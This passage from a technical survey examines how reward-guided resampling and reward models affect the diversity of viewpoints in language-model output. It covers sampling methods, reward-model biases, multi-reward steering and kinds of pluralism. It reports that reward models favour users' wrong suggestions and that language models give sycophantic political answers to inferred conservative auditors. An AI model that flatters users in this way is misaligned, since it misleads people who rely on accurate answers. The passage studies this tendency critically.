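| Best 4 of 16 by entropy | 44.4% | 54.0% | 46.8% | 70.1% |
| Best continuation of each parent | 44.4% | 56.3% | 47.3% | 68.3% |
| Diverse beam search | 44.4% | 58.2% | 47.4% | 71.2% |
| D5P4 | 44.4% | 59.3% | 47.3% | 72.2% |

D5P4 had the highest coverage in both settings without making the average solution worse. Diverse beam search, which also penalizes similarity, came within about a point of it. Changing the order in which the model fills in tokens had a much larger effect than any selection rule, raising the coverage of four independent texts by fifteen points. Sixteen independent texts contained a correct solution 64.3% and 83.6% of the time in the two settings, so someone willing to read sixteen drafts would do better without selection.

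On the open questions of TruthfulQA, the overlap in wording between answers was 39%, compared with 44% for independent texts, and average similarity in meaning was 95.2%, compared with 96.1%. Both differences are small, and the answers could still have taken the same position. In open-ended writing, text quality stayed stable at first as the penalty on similarity increased, but dropped sharply beyond a certain point.

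The rule of one survivor per parent appears to be essential. Lys and colleagues removed it from determinantal selection and compared the result with a sequential Monte Carlo sampler that used the same amount of computation. Without the rule, determinantal selection balanced quality and variety better than the sampler as long as the texts still differed, but with a weak penalty it collapsed to near-copies, as the Monte Carlo sampler did when it resampled too much.

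### Choosing the kind of answer first

The remaining methods choose each view before the model writes an answer, so they do not need to recognize it in unfinished text. *GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) first prompts the model for concepts that could solve the problem, such as theorems, requesting them one at a time and including the earlier ones in each prompt. The model then writes the same number of solutions for each concept.

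On one competition problem, 892 of 1,000 ordinary solutions relied on the same inequality, which consistently led to a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, only 77 did. Across the MATH benchmark, the average number of distinct concepts per problem barely rose, from 3.54 to 3.66, yet the chance that fifty solutions included a correct one improved by 21.8%. This gain probably comes from spreading the attempts more evenly over concepts the model already used. On code, the number of concepts rose more, from 2.66 to 3.87, and the improvement was 11.3%. These gains are somewhat inflated because Handa and colleagues picked the number of concepts that worked best for each case.

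GuidedSampling depends on which ideas the model can list. Qwen2.5-3B proposed 1.13 distinct concepts per programming problem and did worse than with ordinary sampling. Given concepts from a Llama model, which proposed 7.58 per problem, it did better than with ordinary sampling. On CommonSenseQA, where the useful ideas are vague, GuidedSampling lowered the success rate by 3.3%. Positions on compulsory voting may be easier to name than hints for a common-sense question, but nobody has tested this.

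GuidedSampling uses no reward, so it has no tilted target to preserve, and it doesn't preserve the base shares either. Instead, it gives each entry the model lists an equal number of drafts. If the model lists A, B and C, each gets a third of the drafts, but if it lists two arguments for A as separate entries, A gets half. Splitting a view into separate entries therefore changes its share of the drafts, which it did not do under base shares.

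*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) bases the share of each kind of answer on real examples. A language model compares small batches of documents and lists the attributes on which they differ. It merges duplicate attributes, then labels the whole collection with the resulting set. To produce a new example, the system samples a combination of attributes according to how often they occur together, and a model produces text or an image to match.

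This method was tested on text, images, web pages and 3D models. The weather reports covered ten cities where the true range of conditions was known. A model given only the prompt produced 21% of the real combinations. Putting all the example reports into the prompt raised this to 24%, and drawing the attributes first raised it to 68%. The model could evidently write the missing reports, but rarely did so unless the attributes were drawn first.

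The closest they came to testing human outlooks was a simulation of people asking a chatbot for programming help. They measured the share of real behaviour patterns that at least one simulated user showed.

| Model | Prompt only | With invented personas | With sampled attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 59% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 42% | 78% |

The personas, short descriptions of fictional people, reduced coverage in two of these three models. They appear to be a poor substitute for knowing how real users differ. In another test, an agent was asked for twenty folding chairs. Telling it to make each chair different from the last increased variety but lowered the quality score from 82 to 71. Sampled attributes gave the most varied set and a quality score of 84.

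This method tries to match the distribution of the chosen collection, again without using a reward. For political questions, the choice of collection would determine the result. Newspaper opinion pages would give the shares of views among people who write for newspapers, and a survey would give different shares.

Either way of choosing the view first could be combined with steering. An operator would set a share for each view, draw a view according to those shares, tell the model to argue for it, and run reward-weighted resampling only among texts written with that instruction. The target is then each view's share times the tilted distribution within that view, as in the derivation above, and the sampler doesn't need to label unfinished texts by view. The instruction changes what the model writes, because an essay for C written on request may be more one-sided than one written without the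 instruction. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the model follows its instructions, two people who each ask once would get different views 62% of the time at any β.

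## Whose opinions the reward favours, and steering with several rewards

An operator who picks the view before steering has to set a share for each view. In ordinary steering, nobody sets these shares explicitly. They depend on the base model and on the reward's score for each view, and resampling amplifies any difference in score. The effect on pluralism therefore depends on which opinions and styles a reward model scores highly, which several groups have measured.

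### Reward models and survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with human survey respondents. Each model scored every possible answer to a multiple-choice question, and Elle converted the scores into an opinion distribution:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all answers).

This equals the tilted target at β = 1 for a base model that gives all answers equally often. The human opinions came from OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, and PRISM, which has people's feedback on conversations with language models. Each sorts its respondents into 60 groups, by traits such as age, education and religion. Elle's alignment score is 1 if the model's distribution matches a group's exactly and 0 if the two are as far apart as possible.

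On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the reward model. The choice of model affected the score more than the choice of group did. But the order of groups, from best matched to worst, was largely similar across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education, while groups with more extreme political ideologies were matched less well. Replacing one of these reward models with another would therefore often leave the same groups at a disadvantage.

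The alignment scores are less useful for predicting the effects of steering. If two answers score 0.5 apart, Elle's formula gives them 62% and 38%, which might match a divided public well. A sampler with the same reward and β = 0.1 would produce them in a ratio of about 148 to 1. The tilted target depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as the ranking of the answers. Elle argues that only the ranking matters, because reward models with the same rankings lead to the same trained model, but this holds for best-of-n and not for the tilted target.

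Elle also tried to move the scores towards a particular group by describing that group in the prompt. This rarely helped, and most models matched the group better without the description. The experiments are from 2024 and used models that are now old.

Newer work traces some of these preferences to the language model that developers build the reward model from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used ten leading reward models to score every word or word piece in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

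To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data. The gap narrowed during training, and offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 human comparisons. Even then, a model built on Qwen still differed from the other two. One-word answers are very different from essays, but the result means that an operator can change the values in a reward by changing the base model, without changing whose preferences the reward learned from.

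A reward model with a good benchmark score can still be biased. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 reward models on social stereotypes. Leading models gave higher scores to text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also to text that repeated stereotypes about gender and profession. Averaging these opposite tendencies can make a model look neutral. Across 24 models, benchmark scores correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

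### Preferences for style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared the preferences of reward models and language-model judges with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time.

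The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they conflicted with the human majority in only about 15% of cases because most people liked the lists too. Even a reward that accurately reflects the majority can therefore push nearly all output into one format.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found further preferences in five reward models, four of them recent. All five scored a direct wrong answer above the same answer with an expression of doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion. Some newer models penalized long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias tends to redirect optimization towards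 others.

The penalty for expressing doubt might also lower the score of an essay that weighs both sides without choosing one. Fein and colleagues used questions with correct answers, so they did not test this.

### How pooled comparisons hide disagreement

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many people without recording who made which one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring y1 to y2 is

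1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y1) − r(y2)))).

If 70% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, the best fit is a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if everyone had a mild preference for X and chose it seven times out of ten, so we can't tell from the reward whether people disagree.

With equal base shares and β = 1, this reward happens to reproduce the division, with 70% of texts for X and 30% for Y. At β = 0.1, the odds become about 4,800 to 1 in favour of X. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that many datasets store only the majority's choice. The 30% may therefore disappear before training begins.

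Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the dilemma with users split 51% to 49% between two answers. A system that always gives the more popular answer leaves 49% of users dissatisfied, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. Best-of-n comes close to always giving the more popular answer, even with few candidates, if the reward consistently scores that answer slightly higher.

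### Averaging rewards or drawing one per run

Developers who train a separate reward for each of two groups can steer with the average of the two rewards, weighted by group size. Or they can pick one group's reward at random before each run, with probability proportional to the group's size, and use it for the whole run.

In the following example, the base model gives answer X 40% of the time, answer Y 40%, and a balanced answer M 20%. All texts with the same answer get the same score.

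| | X | Y | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the 70% group | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Score from the 30% group | −1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

At β = 0.1, the averaged reward multiplies the base shares of X, Y and M by exp(4), exp(−4) and exp(2), which gives 21.8, 0.007 and 1.48 before normalization. With the 70% group's reward alone, the multipliers are exp(10), exp(−10) and exp(2), so X gets 99.98% of the output. With the other group's reward alone, Y gets 99.98%.

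| Method | X | Y | M | Two users get different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | 40% | 20% | 64% |
| Averaged rewards, β = 1 | 54% | 24% | 22% | 60% |
| One reward per run, β = 1 | 54% | 29% | 17% | 59% |
| Averaged rewards, β = 0.1 | 93.6% | 0.03% | 6.3% | 12% |
| One reward per run, β = 0.1 | 70% | 30% | 0.02% | 42% |

Averaging the rewards and drawing one reward for each run give results that hardly differ when steering is gentle. When steering is strong, averaging almost removes the smaller group's favourite answer, while drawing one reward for each run almost removes the only answer that both groups score above zero.

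Averaging can favour a compromise that both groups like over the majority's favourite. If the groups were equal in size, X and Y would both average 0 and M would make up 65% of the output. X overtakes M once the larger group's share exceeds about 57%. If both groups gave M a score of 0.6 instead of 0.2, M would make up 79% of the output even with the 70% to 30% split. Drawing one reward per run would still leave M below 1%, because each run would favour one group's first choice.

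Averaging also requires scores on a common scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn that scores from different reward models are not comparable, because each model has its own scale. If the smaller group's reward model used numbers twice as large, the averages would be 0.1, −0.1 and 0.26, and M would rise from 6% to 69% of the output even though people's preferences had not changed. Drawing a reward per run avoids this problem, because the sampler never adds scores from different models.

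However, drawing one reward per run leaves almost no variety within a run. Someone who asks for sixteen drafts gets sixteen for X or sixteen for Y. A sampler could instead split the particles, steering eleven with the larger group's reward and five with the smaller group's, and resample each set separately. The reader would see both positions in roughly the right proportions. To keep M as well, the operator would need a third reward that ranks M first, and would have to decide how many particles to steer with that reward.

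### Rewards that match the annotators' disagreement

Group rewards require someone to define the groups. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by learning a small set of weighted rewards directly from the votes. Their criterion is pairwise calibration, which means that for any two answers, the total weight of the rewards that score the first one higher should equal the share of people who prefer it. A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this weight and this share, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers from the base model, is at most ε.

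In the example, the two group rewards with weights 0.7 and 0.3 are perfectly calibrated. The averaged reward always ranks X above M and M above Y, so it is off by 0.3 on every pair, a squared error of 0.09.

The paper proves that the number of rewards needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of how many people vote. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues train the rewards one after another, fitting the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error.

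They tested this on four datasets, using up to eight rewards built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On each dataset, two to four rewards were enough to beat the lowest error that any single reward could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six. The rewards also ranked 100 candidate texts per prompt differently from each other, which suggests they would select different outputs. In one dataset, the votes came from reward models, not people.

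Another theorem bounds the total weight of rewards that represent extreme views. A reward counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with randomly chosen people is greater than c times the rate for the best possible single reward, plus a margin that depends on ε. For any c of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the total weight, and removing them keeps the error within a known limit.

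This guarantee is weakest where people disagree most. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets, the majority option received 63% of the votes on average, so even the best single reward fails to match people's votes about 37% of the time. If c is above 2.7, the threshold exceeds 100% and no reward can count as an outlier. If c is smaller, outliers can hold more than half the weight under the theorem.

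Pairwise votes also can't show which answer people like best. Suppose half the public ranks X first, then M, then Y, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly. The splits would be the same if half ranked M first, then X, then Y, and the other half ranked them in reverse. Drawing one reward per run at a small β would eliminate M in the first case and X in the second, so two perfectly calibrated sets of rewards can produce very different output. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot recover these fuller rankings.

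They also say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. Sampling one reward at a time makes a neutral answer rare unless it scores highest under at least one of the rewards.

### Rewards adapted to one person

Barreto and colleagues resolve the 51% to 49% dilemma by choosing the answer after learning who is asking. In their reward-feature model, the reward for person h is

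r_h(y) = w_1 φ_1(y) + w_2 φ_2(y) + … + w_d φ_d(y).

Each person has their own weights w for a shared set of features φ. Training fits the features to comparisons that record which rater made them. For a new user, the system fits only the weights, which takes about 30 ranked pairs of answers.

The test used 500 simulated users. Each liked or disliked thirteen measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. For each prompt, the system picked the best of up to 40 answers from two Gemma models, once with the adapted reward and once with the same reward for everyone. The simulated users preferred the adapted choice more often, and its advantage grew with the number of answers. With ten ranked pairs, the model predicted about 70% of preferences correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance.

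These simulated preferences concern style, so the experiment shows that best-of-n can serve different tastes in writing, but not that it can serve different political outlooks. In a second test, existing reward models simulated the users. The adapted reward matched or beat the shared one in most cases, but each simulated user was an average over many people.

In the paper's theory, collecting more comparisons from each of a fixed number of raters cannot reduce the error bound to zero. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater.

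### Retraining under alternating rewards

Developers increasingly train new models on selected output from older ones, so a preference in the reward can compound over generations. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse this process for two rewards. To select each training text, a system generates K candidates, picks reward r1 with probability q or r2 otherwise, and draws one candidate in proportion to exp(r). The next model learns the distribution of the selected texts exactly. With many candidates, one generation changes the probability of a text y by the factor

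q exp(r1(y))/Z1 + (1 − q) exp(r2(y))/Z2,

where Z1 and Z2 are the current averages of exp(r1) and exp(r2). This is the same as drawing one reward per run at β = 1, repeated in every generation.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The rewards are bounded, and the sets of texts that come within ε of each reward's maximum don't overlap. The first model gives some probability to both sets.
- For every text outside these two sets, the factor above stays below some fixed number less than 1 in every generation.
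- Each reward scores the other reward's favourites lower than its own by at least a gap Δ.

Under these assumptions, all probability eventually moves to the two sets of favourites. The first set's share ends up between (q − κ)/(1 − κ) and q/(1 − κ), where κ = exp(−(Δ − 2ε)) measures how much each reward also boosts the other's favourites. (The paper allows a different gap for each reward.) As the gap grows, the share approaches q, whatever the first model's shares were. With a single reward, the model would instead collapse onto that reward's favourites.

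In the example with X, Y and M, the gap is 2, so X's share should end up between 65% and 81%. Iterating the formula gives 76% for X and 24% for Y. M shrinks from 20% to about 2% in ten generations and keeps shrinking. The theorem guarantees that each reward's favourite survives, but under its second assumption, a compromise that neither reward ranks near the top disappears. If both groups scored M above about 0.43, the assumption would fail and M would persist.

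Falahati and colleagues interpret the limit as a fair bargain. When the gap is large, it maximizes the weighted Nash product

(u1 − d1)^q × (u2 − d2)^(1−q),

where u is a group's average reward and d is what the group would get if the other side's favourite always won. But this result compares only mixtures of the two favourites. With the original scores, a 70% to 30% mixture of X and Y has a product of 1.09, while always giving M has a product of 1.2. By the paper's own standard, the compromise that retraining eliminates would have been the fairer outcome.

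The experiments support the theory only in part. Falahati and colleagues retrained an image model with rewards for different classes of object, such as aeroplanes. Their entropy figures correspond to 1.03 effective classes with one reward, 3.0 with two rewards drawn equally often and 5.4 with five. But when they drew one reward 30% of the time and another 70%, the effective number was only 1.04. A 30% to 70% mixture of two classes would have 1.8, so the less frequent preference had nearly vanished.

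In a simulation, the model also converged on a compromise when the two optima were close together. The main text experiment rewarded GPT-2 for two different output lengths. Lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart, but the experiment did not measure the diversity of viewpoints.

### Do personal rewards isolate people in their own views?

Halpern and colleagues object that personalizing rewards to each person's preferences may create echo chambers, in which people rarely encounter a position they don't already hold. The example shows why measuring variety across the whole public doesn't reveal this problem. If the sampler draws a group's reward at random for each run, 70% of answers argue for X and 30% for Y. If it matches the reward to the reader's group, the shares are the same, and two randomly chosen users still get different answers 42% of the time. But a supporter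 of X who asks ten times has a 97% chance of seeing at least one answer for Y when the reward is drawn at random, and practically no chance when it is matched to their group.

Halpern and colleagues reply that a small set of shared rewards limits how closely the output can follow any one person. This helps keep readers from each ending up in a bubble of their own, but matching each reader to the nearer of two rewards isolates them from the other side as completely as a personal reward would. The reply works better when the system picks one of the shared rewards at random or shows answers from all of them.

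A system without personal rewards can also tell people what they want to hear. Fein and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favour answers that agree with users' wrong suggestions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six language models, which leaned left by default, gave more right-leaning political answers when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Avoiding personal rewards would not remove this tendency, and a single pooled reward can give everyone the majority's view.

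Developers can also reduce the tendency directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds rewards from written criteria, so developers can see and adjust how much each criterion contributes. Penalizing flattery made the scores less sensitive to whether a user had said they liked or disliked a text. This reduces agreement that developers did not intend, but a reward deliberately fitted to someone's political preferences would still favour those preferences.

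With the reward-feature model, an operator could fit personal weights only for features of style, such as length and formatting, and use common weights for features that track a text's position. Barreto and colleagues did not test this division. People would get answers in the form they prefer without the reward being fitted to their viewpoints. This would require features that separate style from viewpoint, but the two can overlap, for instance when one side of a debate argues mainly through personal stories and the other through statistics.

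## What resampling does to three kinds of pluralism

An operator could fit a reward to each reader's taste in style but weight viewpoints the same way for everyone. Whether the result would be pluralistic depends on what "pluralism" means, since the word can refer to a thesis about values or to several properties of a model's output.

### Pluralism as a thesis about values

Moral value pluralism is the claim that there are several values, such as liberty and friendship, that do not reduce to each other or to a single supervalue. Monists think there is only one ultimate value. Many utilitarians, for instance, think friendship and knowledge are valuable only because they contribute to well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes moral value pluralism from political pluralism and from relativism. Political pluralism concerns how far governments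 may restrict people in acting on their values. Relativism differs because a value pluralist need not think that all value systems are equally true.

The thesis doesn't settle how varied a chatbot's answers should be. A monist who is unsure which policy best promotes well-being may want to hear every argument. A pluralist may decide that equal participation in voting outweighs liberty, and be content with a chatbot that argues for compulsory voting.

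A reward gives each text a single number, so any two texts either tie or differ by a definite amount. Some pluralists believe that certain values cannot be ranked against each other. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, acknowledge that most of machine learning is incompatible with this view.

Giving two incomparable texts the same reward doesn't represent their incomparability. If an essay for liberty and an essay for equal participation are incomparable, a small improvement in the first does not make it better than the second. But if the improvement adds 0.05 to its reward, resampling at β = 0.01 multiplies its odds against the other essay by 148. Other pluralists, such as the philosopher James Griffin, deny that plural values have to be incomparable. They could accept a reward as a record of how someone weighed the values in a particular case.

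### Three properties of a model's output

Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism for models. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective when a user or operator asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

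A model can have any one of these properties without the others. The table describes three imaginary chatbots and a public in which 50% hold view A on compulsory voting, 30% hold B and 20% hold C.

| Chatbot | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sets out A, B and C, whatever the user requests | yes | no | no |
| Argues for one view, drawn at random in the public's shares, whatever the user requests | no | no | yes |
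| Argues for A unless the user requests B or C | no | yes | no |

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that any claim of pluralism must name the people whose views count. Across 29 papers, they identified 38 pairings of a kind of pluralism with a reference group. Only four pairings concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those used the views of a particular country or subgroup as the standard.

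### Overton pluralism can rise while variety falls

Suppose 10% of the unsteered model's essays fairly present all three views, and the rest argue for A, B or C in the usual proportions. A one-sided essay covers a third of the views, so average coverage is 0.40. If balanced essays get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, then at β = 0.25 the balanced ones make up 86% of the output and average coverage rises to 0.91. The output becomes more uniform, with the chance that two users get different kinds of essay falling from 68% to 26%, but far more readers encounter view C.

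Losing lineages by chance does little harm here, because every balanced essay that survives contains all three views. Misjudged openings are a greater risk. An essay that takes the views in turn looks like an argument for A until it reaches B. If the scorer rates only the text so far, resampling could drop that essay in favour of essays that signal their balance in the first sentence, and the survivors might all follow one template.

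A reward trained on pooled human comparisons may not favour balanced essays. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard training method, given unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, ranks texts by their Borda score. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the text to a randomly chosen alternative. It favours texts that most people find acceptable over texts that have both strong supporters and strong opponents. A fair account of all three views could score well, but so could a bland essay in which no side recognizes its own position.

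Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured whether people recognize their own position in model answers. They recruited 1,208 people, representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it. They also voted on statements by other participants, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group gives it an average rating of at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over all questions.

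| System | All viewpoints count equally | Viewpoints weighted by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3-27B (lowest) | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| All eight models' answers together | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| Hypothetical model that covers one viewpoint per question | 0.169 | 0.524 |

The hypothetical model in the last column always covers the largest group. Only DeepSeek V3 beat it. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which about 66% of participants held, and the other seven models covered none.

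Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings for three newer models on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. All these models are more than a year old, so the scores may not hold for current systems.

An operator might want to use such predictions as a reward for resampling. They were off by 0.66 points on average and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet first among the original eight models on the political questions, although human ratings had placed it seventh. Hard selection would favour whatever features of an answer cause this kind of error. The predictions also relied on each participant's written view and ratings of other answers, so they are available only for questions people have already answered.

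A reward for perceived neutrality would be a poor substitute, because a generic centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out every minority view. Across seven models, those with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more politically slanted to raters in an earlier study, though the correlation between OvertonScore and perceived neutrality (−0.41) could easily be chance with so few models.

Rewarding coverage alone also has a loophole, because a model can raise its coverage by listing more positions. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of presented views that people support. An essay with A, B, C and three invented positions has full coverage but a validity of 0.5.

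Developers can also train a model for this goal. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives in one answer, instead of merging the answers of several models. None of these studies applied resampling.

### Steerable pluralism needs a new reward for each request

When a user requests an argument for C, steering is meant to narrow the output. With a reward of 1 for C and 0 for A and B, 93% of texts in the tilted target argue for C at β = 0.25, and 99.98% do at β = 0.1. The operator can change the reward between requests, so the next user can get an equally strong argument for A from the same model. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalized reward models among the methods for this kind of pluralism.

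The method fails if the model hardly ever writes the requested view. *POW* (2025), an audit of political positions, found that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that are both economically right-wing and socially liberal. If one text in 10,000 argued for C, such texts would still make up 69% of the tilted target at β = 0.1, but only 0.16% of runs with sixteen independent particles would include one. An operator would then have to change the prompt or the model.

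Strong steering can also caricature a group. Suppose a user wants answers typical of young voters, of whom 15% support A, 25% support B and 60% support C. The table shows how far the output's shares are from these, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences).

| Steering towards C | A | B | C | Distance from young voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.40 |
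| β = 0.5 | 22% | 13% | 65% | 0.12 |
| β = 0.25 | 4% | 3% | 93% | 0.33 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.98% | 0.40 |

Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how much closer steering brings the output to real data about the group, because a large change in the output is not evidence that it represents the group accurately. For young voters, the improvement is 0.28 at β = 0.5, 0.07 at β = 0.25 and practically zero at β = 0.1.

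### Distributional pluralism and the size of the tilt

A tilt preserves each view's share only if the average of exp(r(y)/β) is the same for every view. Otherwise the shares change, and they get closer to a population's shares only if the unsteered model was wrong in the opposite direction and the tilt is not too strong.

Take a public that is 30% for A, 30% for B and 40% for C. The unsteered model, at 50%, 30% and 20%, is at a distance of 0.20. The earlier reward that favours C moves the output to 33%, 32% and 35% at β = 1, which reduces the distance to 0.05. At β = 0.25 the same reward produces 4%, 16% and 80%, at a distance of 0.40. To match the public exactly, each view would need the reward

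β × log(public share / unsteered share),

plus any constant. An ordinary reward model has no reason to produce these values, because people's preferences between texts carry no information about how often a particular model writes each view.

The starting shares are often wrong. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models before and after their developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions and human preferences. They measured how far the models' answers to survey questions were from people's answers, using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. An operator who steers a chat model therefore usually starts from a distribution that fine-tuning has distorted. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

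Even when the reward favors no view, resampling eliminates some lineages by chance. This doesn't change each view's average share across many runs, but the shares within a single run can differ greatly from the public's.

Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a single distance can hide the disappearance of a minority view. If the public splits 50%, 30% and 20% across views A, B and C, an output split of 70%, 18% and 12% has a distance of 0.20, but so does a split of 50%, 50% and 0%, which leaves out C.

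### Estimating a population's shares

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related failure called majority-default collapse, in which a model concentrates probability on one answer even though the population gives substantial support to others. Its data come from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. In 56.8% of the question-country pairs, no answer has more than 60% support. The paper describes these pairs as having no clear majority, although an answer with 55% support is a majority in the usual sense. In the remaining 43.2%, a concentrated output may be accurate.

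In their method, published in September 2026, a language model picks relevant traits for each question and country from a fixed list, always including age and gender. The system combines these traits into groups, such as young religious women, using public population statistics. It generates several perspectives for each group and has a model predict an answer distribution from each perspective. It then averages the distributions within each group and then across groups, without using a reward or resampling.

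The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance from the real survey answers. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, averages the predictions of models fine-tuned on texts from different communities.

| Model | Asked directly | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

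The gains were largest where opinion was divided. Several perspectives per group were essential. Using only one increased Qwen2.5-7B's distance to public opinion from 0.211 to 0.314 on the countries with detailed survey data. Real survey answers were better training material for one of the four models, Mistral-7B, which came closer to the public on new questions after fine-tuning on them (0.217) than with Demographic Pluralism (0.292).

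Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population, even though the aim was to match the population. The predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so equal weights reduced the influence of the worst estimates. Equal weights also make the result depend on how the groups are defined, so the weights are worth checking on each new task. Wu, Chen and colleagues also caution that the generated perspectives may reproduce stereotypes.

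For steering, the method could supply the shares an operator needs to choose a view before the model writes. Nobody has tested this use, and multiple-choice answers are much easier to count than essays. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* addresses open-ended text without a preset list of opinions. It estimates the range of human responses from a sample and locates where model outputs concentrate.

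### Returning a slate of texts

The eight models in the Overton benchmark covered far more viewpoints together than any of them did alone. A system could similarly return a slate of several texts, each arguing for one view. But if it picks the texts with the highest rewards, they may all argue for A.

Online deliberation platforms face the same problem when they pick a few opinions from thousands. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) treats this as a committee election, in which participants approve or reject opinions and an algorithm selects k of them. A common guarantee, justified representation, requires that whenever a group of at least n/k of the n participants all approve the same opinion, at least one member of the group approves a selected opinion.

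Suppose that of 100 people, 50 hold view A, 30 hold B and 20 hold C, and each approves only texts for their own view. On a slate of three, a group needs at least 34 members to be guaranteed a text. Only A's group is that large, so three texts for A satisfy the guarantee. A slate of four must include a text for B, but C is guaranteed one only if the slate has at least five. A designer who limits the slate to three therefore allows C to go unrepresented.

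Even with five texts, the guarantee allows one for A, one for B and three for C. Balanced justified representation also requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people, here 20. This rules out that slate, which would leave 30 supporters of A without a text of their own. Hafid and colleagues add a rule against redundancy that treats two opinions as near-duplicates if almost the same people approve them. Sixteen paraphrases of one argument would then count as one opinion. In tests on real deliberation data, no algorithm was best on every criterion, but theirs offered the best compromise between representation and diversity for slates of up to about five opinions.

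To apply such a rule to a language model's texts, a system would need people's approvals or reliable predictions of them. It would also need candidate texts for every view, so it should draw the slate from independent texts or from the output of a sampler that preserves lineages.

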